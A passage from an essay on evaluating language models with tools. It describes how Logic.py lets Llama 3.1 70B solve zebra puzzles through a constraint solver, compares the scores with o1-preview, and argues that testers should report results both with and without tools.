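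*Logic.py* (Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral, 2025) connects Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to a constraint solver. The model first describes what a solution looks like, for example that there are six houses and each has a different owner. It then turns each clue into a line or two of code, and the solver finds an arrangement that fits the clues. If the code doesn't run or the constraints contradict each other, the model starts again. The model's instructions explain the programming language but include no complete zebra puzzle.

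| ZebraLogic score | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 73.6% | 6.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with the solver | 97.9% | 88.9% | 91.4% |
| o1-preview alone | 98.6% | 60.8% | 71.4% |

Llama's score rose by 66.5 points without further training. With the solver, it beat o1-preview, a reasoning model that had scored almost three times as high as Llama alone. Both are general language models, so restricting the population to language models doesn't solve the problem. The tester also has to apply the same tool rules to every model.

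The table also helps show how the solver changes what the puzzles test. Without the solver, Llama's score falls by 68 points from easy puzzles to hard ones, which are mostly larger. With the solver, it falls by only 9 points. Larger puzzles are harder mainly because there are more possibilities to search, and the solver now does that search. As Kesseli and colleagues put it, the model "just needs to be able to reason about the clues themselves". Its remaining work is mostly reading comprehension and programming.

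A puzzle may be just as good a test of intelligence when the model can use a solver, because the model still has to translate the problem into a precise form. People had to do this work for the General Problem Solver, and in many jobs it is the hard part. Software can already search for a staff rota, but finding out which rules matter and stating them correctly takes more judgement. A model that recognises when a solver would help, and uses it properly, arguably shows more general ability than one that works through thousands of cases by itself.

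Zebra puzzles test this skill only lightly, however, because their clues use a few standard phrases, such as "directly left of" and "somewhere to the left of". A keyword program like Sanghi and Dowe's could probably translate most of them for a solver, and the two together might score close to 100% without a language model. If so, the objection that a solver does only half the task fails for zebra puzzles, because translating their clues doesn't require general ability either.

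A correct program also reveals more for some puzzles than for others. One memorised program can solve every Sudoku, and another can solve every standard Tower of Hanoi, so success may show little more than recall. But each zebra puzzle needs its own constraints, which the model has to work out from the clues. A harder test of translating clues into constraints would use ordinary, varied language and include some puzzles with two solutions or none. The model would then have to notice that something was missing or contradictory and ask about it. Kesseli and colleagues' system restarts when it finds a contradiction but doesn't check for a second solution, although the solver could.

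Testers should therefore turn tools off to measure deduction, and usually leave them on to find out how useful a model will be at work. Publishing both scores would show how much of the result depends on the solver. Neither score would show how much the model had practised, because testers can't remove what it learned in training.
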